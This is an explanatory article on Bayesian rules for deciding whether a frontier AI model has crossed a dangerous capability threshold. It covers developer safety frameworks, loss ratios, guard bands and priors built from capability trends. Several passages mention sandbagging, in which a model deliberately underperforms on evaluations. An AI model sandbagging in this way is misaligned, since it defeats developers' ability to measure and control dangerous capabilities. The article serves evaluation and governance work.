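# Bayesian decision rules for declaring an AI capability threshold crossed

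## Declaring a capability threshold crossed: the decision and its two errors

A Bayesian decision rule for capability thresholds is a way to decide whether an AI model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards when its test results are inconclusive. The developer first combines earlier knowledge with the test results to get a probability that the model has reached the dangerous level. It then compares that probability with a cutoff, which depends on how harmful it would be to declare the threshold crossed when it hasn't been, or to miss a crossing that has happened. Statisticians have long used such rules in fields such as medicine and quality control. Their use on AI models remains a proposal, and no AI developer appears to publish such a calculation.

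The rule would help AI companies carry out an existing promise. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting out thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without mitigation (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Most developers have since written these as capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards will apply. A developer's formal decision on whether a model has crossed one is called a determination.

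### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical example. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives people with only basic technical training help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The help must be meaningful compared with the tools available in 2021. Once OpenAI determines that a model has reached High, it must protect the model with security controls and may not release it until safeguards against misuse are in place. The higher "Critical" threshold covers abilities such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, the framework requires safeguards even during development, and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

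A determination binds some developers less tightly. For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its earlier policies listed required controls for each level, but the current one mostly requires a strong argument that the risk is contained.

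Regulators also use a cruder measure, the compute threshold, which is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. Anyone with access to the training records can check this number, and it can be forecast before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that better algorithms may produce a high-risk system with less compute than people once thought necessary, while a large model may have only benign abilities. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter.

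A risk threshold is a limit on harm, usually expressed as a likelihood paired with a severity. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, but think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine a decision. They advise companies to use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

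A developer that follows that advice and relies on capability thresholds no longer has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe each time it releases a model, but it does have to find out what the model can do, which is also difficult.

### Why the answer stays uncertain

A capability threshold describes what would happen if certain people used a model for certain ends. A developer cannot test this directly by giving a model without safeguards to a few hundred novices and counting how many weapons they build, so it gives the model substitute tasks. For example, OpenAI tests for sensitive information across five stages of creating a biological threat, including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes, and tests whether the model can work with tools such as those for ordering materials online.

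Scores on such tasks can mislead in both directions. A model may answer written questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little use to a beginner in the lab. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a crossing, but that a high score on them does not establish one.

The opposite error comes from testing a model below its best. OpenAI tries to avoid it by testing versions that seldom refuse and giving them the best available scaffolds, the software that provides a model with tools and organises its work. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because users may later find better methods. The elicitation shortfall is the gap between a model's score and what it could score if its abilities were fully drawn out. Simple omissions can cause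 one. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy change log that it admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought a large shortfall unlikely. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The developer cannot directly observe the model's true capability, so it can make two errors when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. A missed crossing is a failure to declare the threshold crossed when the model is above it. The model then goes into use with safeguards designed for a weaker one. A false alarm is a declaration that the model has crossed the threshold when it is still below. The developer then pays for protections the model did not need, legitimate users get refusals, and at OpenAI's Critical level, work on the model may stop altogether.

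With the same tests, a developer can reduce missed crossings only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Developers also learn slowly from experience. A missed crossing may go unnoticed until someone exploits the capability, and after a false alarm, the absence of disaster looks the same as if the safeguards had prevented one.

### Bayes' rule, by counting

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden fact in light of imperfect evidence. Suppose a foundry casts 1,000 steel hooks, and past experience shows that about 100 in every 1,000 have a crack inside. An ultrasound test flags 80 of the 100 cracked hooks and 90 of the 900 sound ones.

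| | Cracked | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An inspector picks up a flagged hook. Of the 170 flagged hooks, 80 are cracked, so the probability that this one is cracked is 80/170, or about 47%. The test is fairly good, but the hook is still more likely to be sound than cracked because there were so many more sound hooks to begin with.

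The 10% chance of a crack before the test is the prior. The likelihood is how probable the observed result is under each possible state of the hook: a flag has a probability of 80% if the hook is cracked and 10% if it is sound. The 47% is the posterior. Bayes' rule is the same count written in probabilities, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(cracked | flagged) = P(flagged | cracked) × P(cracked) / P(flagged) = 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

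If a worn mould had cracked 300 of the 1,000 hooks, the same test would have flagged 240 cracked hooks and 70 sound ones, and the posterior probability that a flagged hook was cracked would be 77%. An inspector who looks only at the flag will therefore misjudge that probability in one of the two batches. An unflagged hook can also be cracked, as 20 of the 830 unflagged hooks (2.4%) are in the original batch.

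Unlike a hook, which is either cracked or sound, an AI model can be capable to different degrees. The prior is therefore a probability distribution over the model's possible capability levels, before taking its own test results into account. The likelihood gives the probability of those results at each level. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior distribution. The crossing probability is the share of the posterior at or above the threshold.

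The other, more awkward difference is that the foundry can base its prior on a count of past hooks, but no one has a thousand past models whose true capability is known. A prior for an AI model has to come from trends, earlier models and judgement. A critic may fairly call it an opinion with a number attached, but experts still rely on such opinions when they don't write the number down. Two experts who agree about what a test measures can read the same score differently because they expected different things of the model. Writing down their priors at least lets others see why they disagree.

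A posterior doesn't settle what to do, because that also depends on how much harm a failure would cause. The inspector might accept a 47% chance of a crack in a coat hook, but even a 2.4% chance would be alarming in a crane hook.

### How developers decide now

Developers currently combine fixed scores with expert judgement, in varying proportions. OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model within its framework's scope. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by outside experts. The group can weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, and it sends recommendations on safeguards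 to OpenAI's leadership, who make the final decision. OpenAI considers both errors. It wants tests with high recall, meaning they miss few real crossings, and high precision, meaning few of the crossings they indicate are false, but it gives no target for either.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts an early warning before the decision. Google sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert assessments as well as scores, to flag that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. After an alert, Google examines the model more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model is far from the dangerous level, Google may move the alert threshold, and if progress speeds up it may test more often. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is a safety buffer. A wider buffer means fewer missed crossings but more alerts that no crossing follows.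 In its account of the process, Google does not state how wide the buffer is or how it chose the width.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified evaluations with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. Its reason was that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative, which correspond to the two errors. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer, because the science of evaluation did not allow confident predictions about the right margin. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer now make the final judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

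When such doubt persists, developers have justified acting by saying that they "cannot rule out" a crossing. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold for this reason, even without direct evidence that they had. It used the wording again for its Astra model in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The formula has the merit that doubt leads to more protection, but taken literally it would treat every case the same way. The foundry inspector cannot rule out a crack in any hook, flagged or not, and would have to scrap the whole batch. Developers still find some models below some thresholds, so they must be treating some probability of a crossing as small enough to ignore. One developer could set the cutoff at 2% and another at 20%, and both could describe their decisions in the same words.

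### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

The best-known early use of this reasoning came when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. At the time, the company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training to refuse dangerous requests and defences against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was a stricter standard, meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, and the capability at issue was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place, so a model too close to call needed those safeguards.

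Anthropic had determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, did not need ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic saw a rising risk that its next models would. When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic announced that it had not yet determined whether the model required ASL-3, and applied the standard anyway. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company calling this step "precautionary and provisional".

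The announcement also gives some idea of the drawbacks of a false alarm. Anthropic added classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They brought a "moderate" increase in computing costs and would sometimes block legitimate questions. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and some of these controls limited how fast data could leave the company's computers. Anthropic said that even if the model proved to be below the threshold, it would benefit from developing and refining the protections before it needed them. The decision was also reversible, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the safeguards if later testing put Opus 4 below the threshold.

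These are sensible reasons of the kind a decision rule would include. If a false alarm does fairly little harm and can be reversed, while a missed crossing might contribute to a mass-casualty attack, it makes sense to act on a modest probability that the threshold has been crossed. But Anthropic did not state that probability in its announcement, or how much worse it considered one error than the other, so an outsider who agrees with the decision still can't tell whether the company would decide the same way about a slightly weaker model.

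### Numbers in the current frameworks

The frameworks behind determinations in late 2026 have not filled this gap. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. But *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement that the model had met a Critical threshold, still refers to the 2025 version.

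These documents give numbers for where a threshold lies or how bad the harm beyond it would be, but not for how sure a company must be that a model has crossed it. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic would count AI research as automated if, among other conditions, models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for several risks, but gives no values. The probability of harm also differs from the probability of a crossing, since a model may be above a threshold and never hurt anyone. Anthropic's policy requires its periodic Risk Reports to discuss whether the company believes its models have crossed the relevant thresholds, but not to give a probability that they have. Google describes how it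 assesses and accepts risk without giving a probability or a measure of how bad an error would be, and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the field's open questions. Better tests would reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it. Every determination made under uncertainty depends on how probable a crossing must be before a developer acts as if it had happened, and developers usually leave that probability unstated.

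## How error costs fix the probability at which to declare

The probability of a crossing at which a developer should declare depends only on how many times worse a missed crossing would be than a false alarm. The developer doesn't have to put a value on either error separately.

### The loss table

In the simplest case, the model is either above the threshold or below it, and the developer either declares or does not. Let M be the cost of a missed crossing and F the cost of a false alarm.

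| | Model above the threshold | Model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | 0 | F |
| Do not declare | M | 0 |

M and F count only the extra cost of the wrong choice over the right one, so correct decisions are entered as zero even though a developer that rightly declares still pays for safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit whether or not the model needs them, and an unprotected model above the threshold does 11 units of harm. If the safeguards prevent all of that harm, F is 1 and M is 11 − 1 = 10. If they prevent only half, a developer that rightly declares still bears 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 units, so M falls to 11 − 6.5 = 4.5 and the case for declaring is weaker.

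Let p be the crossing probability. Declaring is a mistake if the model is below the threshold, which has probability 1 − p. Not declaring is a mistake if the model is above it, which has probability p. The expected loss of each action is the cost of the mistake times its probability:

Declare: (1 − p) × F

Do not declare: p × M

Declaring costs no more than not declaring when (1 − p) × F ≤ p × M. Dividing both sides by F, and writing L for the loss ratio M/F, gives 1 − p ≤ p × L, or 1 ≤ p × (1 + L). The developer should therefore declare when

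p ≥ 1/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the declaration cutoff.

| Loss ratio L | Declaration cutoff | Margin below the threshold, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1 |

The last column applies when the posterior is a normal distribution. It shows how far below the threshold, in posterior standard deviations, the developer's best estimate can be with a declaration still warranted. Raising L from 10 to 1,000 increases this margin only from 1.3 to 3.1. If the posterior is narrow, people who disagree widely about the harm may still agree on whether to declare for most models. But a cutoff of 0.1% depends on the far tail of the posterior, the part a developer knows least about.

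The same arithmetic shows when a test can change the decision. In the foundry example, a flagged hook had a 47% chance of a crack and an unflagged one 2.4%. With L = 10, the inspector scraps the flagged hooks and keeps the rest. With L = 1, the inspector keeps every hook, because even 47% is below the cutoff, and with L = 100, the inspector scraps them all. The two choices have the same expected loss when L equals (1 − p)/p, the break-even loss ratio. This ratio is about 1.1 for a flagged hook and 40.5 for an unflagged one, so the ultrasound result changes the decision only if L lies between those values. A developer could make the same check before paying for an evaluation. It could also postpone the decision and test further, which would add a third row to the loss table.

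### What familiar rules imply

Anyone who declares a capability threshold crossed at a fixed probability is implicitly using a loss ratio, which they can find by solving the formula for L.

| Rule | Declare when the crossing probability is | Implied L |
|---|---|---|
| Declare only if a crossing is 95% certain | at least 95% | 1/19 |
| Declare if a crossing is more likely than not | above 50% | 1 |
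| Declare unless a crossing is ruled out with 95% probability | above 5% | 19 |
| Declare unless it is ruled out with 99% probability | above 1% | 99 |
| Declare unless it is ruled out completely | above 0% | infinite |

Two developers could both say that they require 95% confidence, but one could mean before declaring and the other before deciding not to declare. Their loss ratios would then differ by a factor of 361. The last row shows what "cannot rule out" means literally. Developers do not apply that phrase literally, so their actual loss ratios must be finite.

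These conversions work only if the percentage is a posterior probability. Many of the percentages that come out of statistical software are something else.

### Significance tests, confidence intervals and fixed scores

In a significance test, the tester starts with a hypothesis, such as "the model is below the threshold", and rejects it when the results would be surprising if it were true. The significance level, often 5% or 1%, is the chance of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true. Rejecting this hypothesis when it is true is a false alarm, so the significance level limits false alarms, while the chance of missing a crossing depends on the size of the test.

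Duke University's *Hypothesis Testing* (2012), a set of lecture slides, shows how much the implied ratio can change with the number of readings. In its example, a quantity is either 0 or 1, each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the tester fixes the significance level for rejecting 0 at 1%. With one reading, the tester rejects 0 only if the data are at least 6.2 times as probable under 1 as under 0. The required ratio falls to 0.42 with 25 readings and to 2.5 in a trillion with 100.

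Let 0 stand for a model below the threshold and 1 for a model above it, and suppose both were equally likely beforehand. The three cutoffs are then right for loss ratios of 0.16, 2.4 and about 400 billion. A developer that kept its significance level at 1% while lengthening its test would start by treating a false alarm as six times worse than a missed crossing, and end by treating a missed crossing as hundreds of billions of times worse than a false alarm, even though nobody had changed their opinion about the harm.

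The p-value from such a test is also easy to misread as the probability that the hypothesis is true. It is instead the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, Berger and Sellke (1987) calculated how much the two can differ when the hypothesis is that a quantity has one exact value. Starting from even odds, the hypothesis had a 42% probability of being true when one observation gave a p-value of 0.10, and a 72% probability when 100 observations gave the same p-value.

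This problem is milder for a capability threshold, because the hypothesis covers everything on one side of a line. Casella and Berger (1987) found in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence* that, for such hypotheses, the p-value can fall within the range of posterior probabilities that different priors produce, or on its edge. The p-value may therefore be a fair approximation to the posterior probability for someone with a suitably vague prior, but a developer who has evidence from earlier models rarely has a prior that vague.

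Confidence intervals have the same limitation. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated uses. Any particular interval need not have a 95% chance of containing the true value, because the method doesn't use what the developer knew beforehand.

Suppose a test result is 1.645 standard errors below the threshold, where a standard error is the typical size of the random error in the result. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval then just touches the threshold, and a developer with no prior knowledge could read this as a crossing probability of 5%. Now suppose earlier models had led the developer to expect a capability one standard error above the threshold, with a prior whose standard deviation equals the test's standard error. The posterior is then centred halfway between the expectation and the result, and the crossing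 probability is 32%. If the developer had instead expected a capability three standard errors below the threshold, with a prior of the same width, the crossing probability would be 0.05%, even though the confidence interval is the same in all three cases.

A fixed score cutoff also implies a ratio L, which changes with the precision of the test. If scores measured capability without bias and the developer had no useful prior, a score exactly at the threshold would mean a 50% probability of crossing, so declaring only at or above that score would imply L = 1. Google sets its alert thresholds lower to leave a safety buffer. If such a buffer is two standard deviations wide, the crossing probability at the alert score is 2.3% and the implied ratio is about 43. If the next model is harder to test and the uncertainty doubles, the same buffer is only one standard deviation wide, so the crossing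 probability at the alert score rises to 16% and the implied ratio falls to about 5. The developer then accepts seven times the chance of a missed crossing at that score without having changed its written rule.

### When a larger overshoot does more harm

The loss table assigns the same cost to every missed crossing, although a model barely above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one barely below it. According to the Duke slides, the losses may instead depend on the true value of the quantity. In the simplest version, a missed crossing costs G for each unit of capability above the threshold. The cost of a false alarm can stay fixed at F, since a developer pays about the same for unneeded safeguards however far the model is below the threshold.

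The developer then needs the expected excess, which is the average amount by which the model's capability exceeds the threshold, counting every level below the threshold as zero. For a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, and a threshold T, let z = (m − T)/s. The crossing probability is Φ(z), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. The expected excess is

E = s × [φ(z) + z × Φ(z)]

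where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The developer should declare when G × E ≥ F × (1 − Φ(z)).

Suppose two models each have a crossing probability of 10%, but the posterior standard deviation is 1 unit for the first and 3 units for the second. The original rule gives the same decision for both, whatever L is. But the expected excess is 0.047 units for the first and 0.142 for the second, because the second model may be much further above the threshold if it has crossed it. With F = 1 and G = 15, declaring has an expected loss of 0.9 for either model, while not declaring has an expected loss of 0.71 for the first and 2.13 for the second, so the developer should declare only for the second.

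Graded losses therefore matter most when some models are much less well understood than others, or when the posterior has a long upper tail, for instance because the elicitation shortfall might be large. When the posteriors are about equally wide, a single L based on the typical overshoot usually leads to the same decisions. The width also stops mattering if the loss from a false alarm grows in proportion to the distance below the threshold, because s then cancels from both sides of the comparison.

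The graded version needs a scale on which each extra unit of capability does the same extra harm, and a score built from benchmark results may not have this property. If harm rises faster than the score, the expected loss depends even more on the upper tail, and a small mistake in estimating that tail could reverse the decision. The single cost is cruder, but people outside the company can understand and argue about it.

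### Wald and Bayesian decision theory

The reasoning behind the rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, a 1939 paper by Wald treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem, and defined loss functions, prior distributions and Bayes decision rules. Wald doubted that a prior could always express real beliefs and preferred minimax rules, which minimise the worst-case expected loss. A developer that distrusts priors could also use a minimax rule, but it would still have to choose the losses and would give up whatever it had learned from earlier models.

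Later Bayesian textbooks kept the prior. Berger's *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* (1985), a standard text, covers losses and prior information in separate chapters before the one on Bayesian analysis. Separating them would also be useful for AI thresholds, because people could argue about how bad a missed crossing would be without first agreeing on how capable the model is.

### Approving a production process

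Factories face a similar decision when they judge whether a production process is good enough to approve. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same cutoff for this case. Manufacturers often rate a process by its Cpk, the distance from the average part to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations of the parts. A common requirement is a Cpk of at least 1.33. High capability is the good outcome here, so approving a process whose true Cpk is below 1.33 corresponds to missing a crossing.

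The usual practice is to measure perhaps 20 to 50 parts and approve the process if the estimated index reaches 1.33. For a process exactly at the limit, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. Jiang and Yang would approve only if the probability that the process falls short is at most 1/(1 + L). In effect, the estimate must exceed 1.33 by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. With 32 parts and L = 19, their formula requires an estimate of about 1.69. Requiring the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to clear the limit gives the same margin, but only because their calculation uses no prior information.

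In their simulations of a process exactly at the limit, with samples of 32 parts, the rule cut the expected loss by 39% at L = 2 and by 99% at L = 100. But the calculation in effect counts losses only from approvals, so a factory that rejected every process would have had zero expected loss. The figures also cover only the case in which a fixed limit does worst. In a simulation with skewed measurements and L = 10, the reduction was 4% to 7%.

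In a case study of 880 product dimensions, the fixed limit approved 396. The new rule rejected 41 of those at L = 10 and 76 at L = 50, nearly all close to the limit, and approved none that the fixed limit had rejected. The estimated loss fell by 5% to 90%, depending on L and on whether the measurements followed a bell curve. However, nobody knew which dimensions really fell short, so Jiang and Yang calculated the losses from the same probabilities they had used to make the decisions. A rule that minimises expected loss under those probabilities will always score well by that measure. The changed decisions are more informative, since they suggest that the choice of L matters mainly for borderline cases.

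A rule of this kind also needs accurate probabilities. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds a learned correction to their formula. In simulations, the correction reduced the average gap between the predicted risk and a reference risk from 4.1 to 1.8 percentage points overall, and from 6.7 to 2.9 points near the limit. The reference risk was how often repeated samples from the same process would give an estimate below the limit. This measures how the estimate varies, whereas the decision rule needs the probability that the process itself falls short, so the result does not quite test what the rule needs. Even so, an error of 2.9 points, which hardly matters when the cutoff is 50%, would be nearly three times the size of a 1% cutoff.

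### Guard bands in measurement

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), OIML's reprint of the international guide JCGM 106, explains how to decide whether an item meets a specification when the measurement is uncertain. If an inspector accepts every item that measures within the limit, the chance of error for an item measured right at the limit can be as high as 50%. The guide's remedy is a guard band, a gap between the specified limit and the reading at which the inspector switches from accepting to rejecting. A common guard band is two standard deviations wide, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an item to at most 2.3%.

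The guard band can also protect against the opposite error. In one of the guide's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a typical error of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. The formula then gives a loss ratio of about 1/1,000, which means the police treat a wrongful ticket as roughly a thousand times as bad as letting a speeder go. For an AI threshold, the guard band would normally lie below the threshold, so the developer would declare before its best estimate reached it.

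Another example counts both errors in a production run of resistors, about 10% of which are out of tolerance. With a narrow guard band, inspection of 100 resistors passes 84, one of them faulty, and rejects 16, seven of them sound. A wider band would catch more faulty resistors but also reject more sound ones. The guide gives methods for calculating such trade-offs but does not prescribe one, describing the limits as "business or policy decisions".

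### Where the analogy with AI fails

Those methods require that the item have a single measurable property with an essentially unique true value, and that the inspector have corrected for all known significant systematic errors. An inspector measuring a resistor can meet both conditions. But a model's ability to help someone build a weapon depends on who is using it, with what tools and for how long, so a developer has to specify these before there is a true value to estimate.

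Systematic error is probably a more serious problem than random error. Incomplete elicitation lowers scores, and asking more questions does not average this out. A longer test can even make matters worse by narrowing the interval around a score that is too low. Models may also underperform on purpose. A developer can account for the shortfall in its likelihood function, but it has to estimate how large the shortfall is.

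Factories can also check their decisions by remeasuring a batch with a better instrument and counting how many faulty parts got through. AI developers have no better test to check against, and they make too few threshold decisions to learn their error rates from experience. The argument for minimising expected loss still applies to a single decision, but nobody can confirm afterwards that the probabilities were right.

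The costs are also harder to compare for an AI developer than for a manufacturer. For manufacturing, Jiang and Yang suggest typical loss ratios near 1 for cosmetic features, 5 to 10 for consumer goods and at least 20 for safety-critical parts. A manufacturer can refine these values using its own records of recalls and delays. An AI developer has no record of past catastrophes to consult, and most of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on people outside the company, which makes L harder to estimate and more open to dispute.

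The 10% fault rate in the resistor example came from testing the machine's output with a high-precision instrument. AI developers have no such measured rate to use as a prior, and they expect each new model to be more capable than the ones before it.

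## Building a prior from capability trends and earlier models

A developer without a measured base rate can treat its new model as the next point on a trend. It scores earlier models on a common scale, fits a line through the scores and forecasts the new model's score. That forecast, including its uncertainty, is the prior. After placing the capability threshold on the same scale, the developer can calculate the prior probability that the model crosses it.

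### Choosing a scale

A single benchmark makes a poor scale, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones soon all score near 100%. A capability index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

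Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at distinguishing models with capabilities near 145.4, but worse at distinguishing models further from it.

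Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of benchmark scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link them. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now fits the index with Bayesian methods, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Each model gets a score and a 90% interval. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend in capability against either comes from the benchmark scores rather than an assumption by Epoch.

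The main alternative is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. Hours are easier to understand than index points, but the tasks cover a narrower range of abilities.

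A single number can't show how a model's abilities differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. A developer concerned about biological weapons would do better with an index built from biology tests, but fewer earlier models will have been tested on them, so the trend will be less certain.

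### From the trend to a forecast

Suppose the developer fits a straight line to the scores of n earlier models against their release dates. If s is the typical distance of a model from the line, the variance of the forecast for a new model released at time t is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where tᵢ are the earlier release dates and t̄ is their average. The 1 in the brackets stands for the new model's own scatter around the line. The other two terms cover uncertainty about the line's height and slope, and the last one grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

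Published intervals often describe only the trend line, so a prior based on them can easily leave out the scatter of individual models around it. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This interval covers only the uncertainty in the average pace, and any particular model can land well above or below the line.

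The worked example, which runs through the remaining steps of the procedure, concerns an invented model on an invented index. (It isn't Epoch's index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.) The capability threshold is at 160, and the trend forecasts a score of 150 for the new model. Earlier models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the line itself is uncertain by 6 points at the release date. The standard deviation of the forecast is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points. With a normal distribution, the prior crossing probability is

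Φ((150 − 160)/10) = Φ(−1) = 15.9%

If the developer had counted only the 6 points of uncertainty in the trend line, it would have calculated a probability of 4.8%. At a loss ratio of 10, the cutoff for declaring is 9.1%, so on the prior alone this mistake would have led the developer not to declare the threshold crossed when the correct probability justified doing so.

The normal distribution is also slightly too narrow when the scatter is estimated from only a few models. With eight earlier models, a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom is better. It would raise the crossing probability only from 15.9% to 17.8%. But if the threshold were three standard deviations above the forecast, the probability would rise from 0.13% to 1.2%, which matters a great deal when the loss ratio is 100 or more. The example keeps the normal distribution because the arithmetic is simpler.

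The developer also has to choose which earlier models to include. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains that Epoch and METR have usually fitted their trends to models that beat every previous one when they came out. A trend fitted to these record-setting models forecasts the next record, so it would overestimate the capability of a small, cheap model. For a flagship model, a developer might prefer to use its own earlier flagships.

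A developer can predict a model's capability from its training compute instead of its release date, or from both. The developer knows the compute before running any tests, and release date cannot distinguish between models released in the same month, which may differ greatly in size. However, better algorithms let later models do more with the same compute, so a line fitted to compute alone tends to underestimate new models' capability.

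### Placing the threshold on the scale

Companies describe most capability thresholds in words, and no index has a mark for "helps a novice build a known weapon". The developer needs an intermediate step. Experts might agree, for example, that a model which scores 80% on a certain laboratory test has probably reached the threshold. Rearranging the item response formula gives the capability at which a model should get a score of q:

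C = D + ln(q/(1 − q))/α

For an 80% score, this gives 152 on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and 163 on one like WeirdML, even though the two are equally difficult.

The worked example treats 160 as the exact threshold score, but the experts may be unsure which score corresponds to the threshold. If their uncertainty has a standard deviation of 5 index points, the developer can add its variance to the forecast's. The combined standard deviation would be √(10² + 5²) = 11.2, and the prior crossing probability would be 18.6%.

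Translating from one scale to another can go wrong even when the two agree closely. Ho and colleagues found that their index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. In February 2026, a forecaster used an extended version of Epoch's index to predict the horizons of two new models before METR had measured them. The first estimate put Claude Opus 4.6 far above GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because of one high score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many of the same benchmarks. Adding those scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of a coding benchmark, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus even though neither model had changed. A developer that uses such an index should therefore set its threshold and score its models with the same version, and recalculate both whenever the index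 changes.

The gap between benchmarks and real work is wider. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from Epoch's index with those OpenAI and Google reported for AI used internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If a threshold concerns what people can do with a model in practice, a developer that sets it from benchmark results alone may set it too low and raise false alarms.

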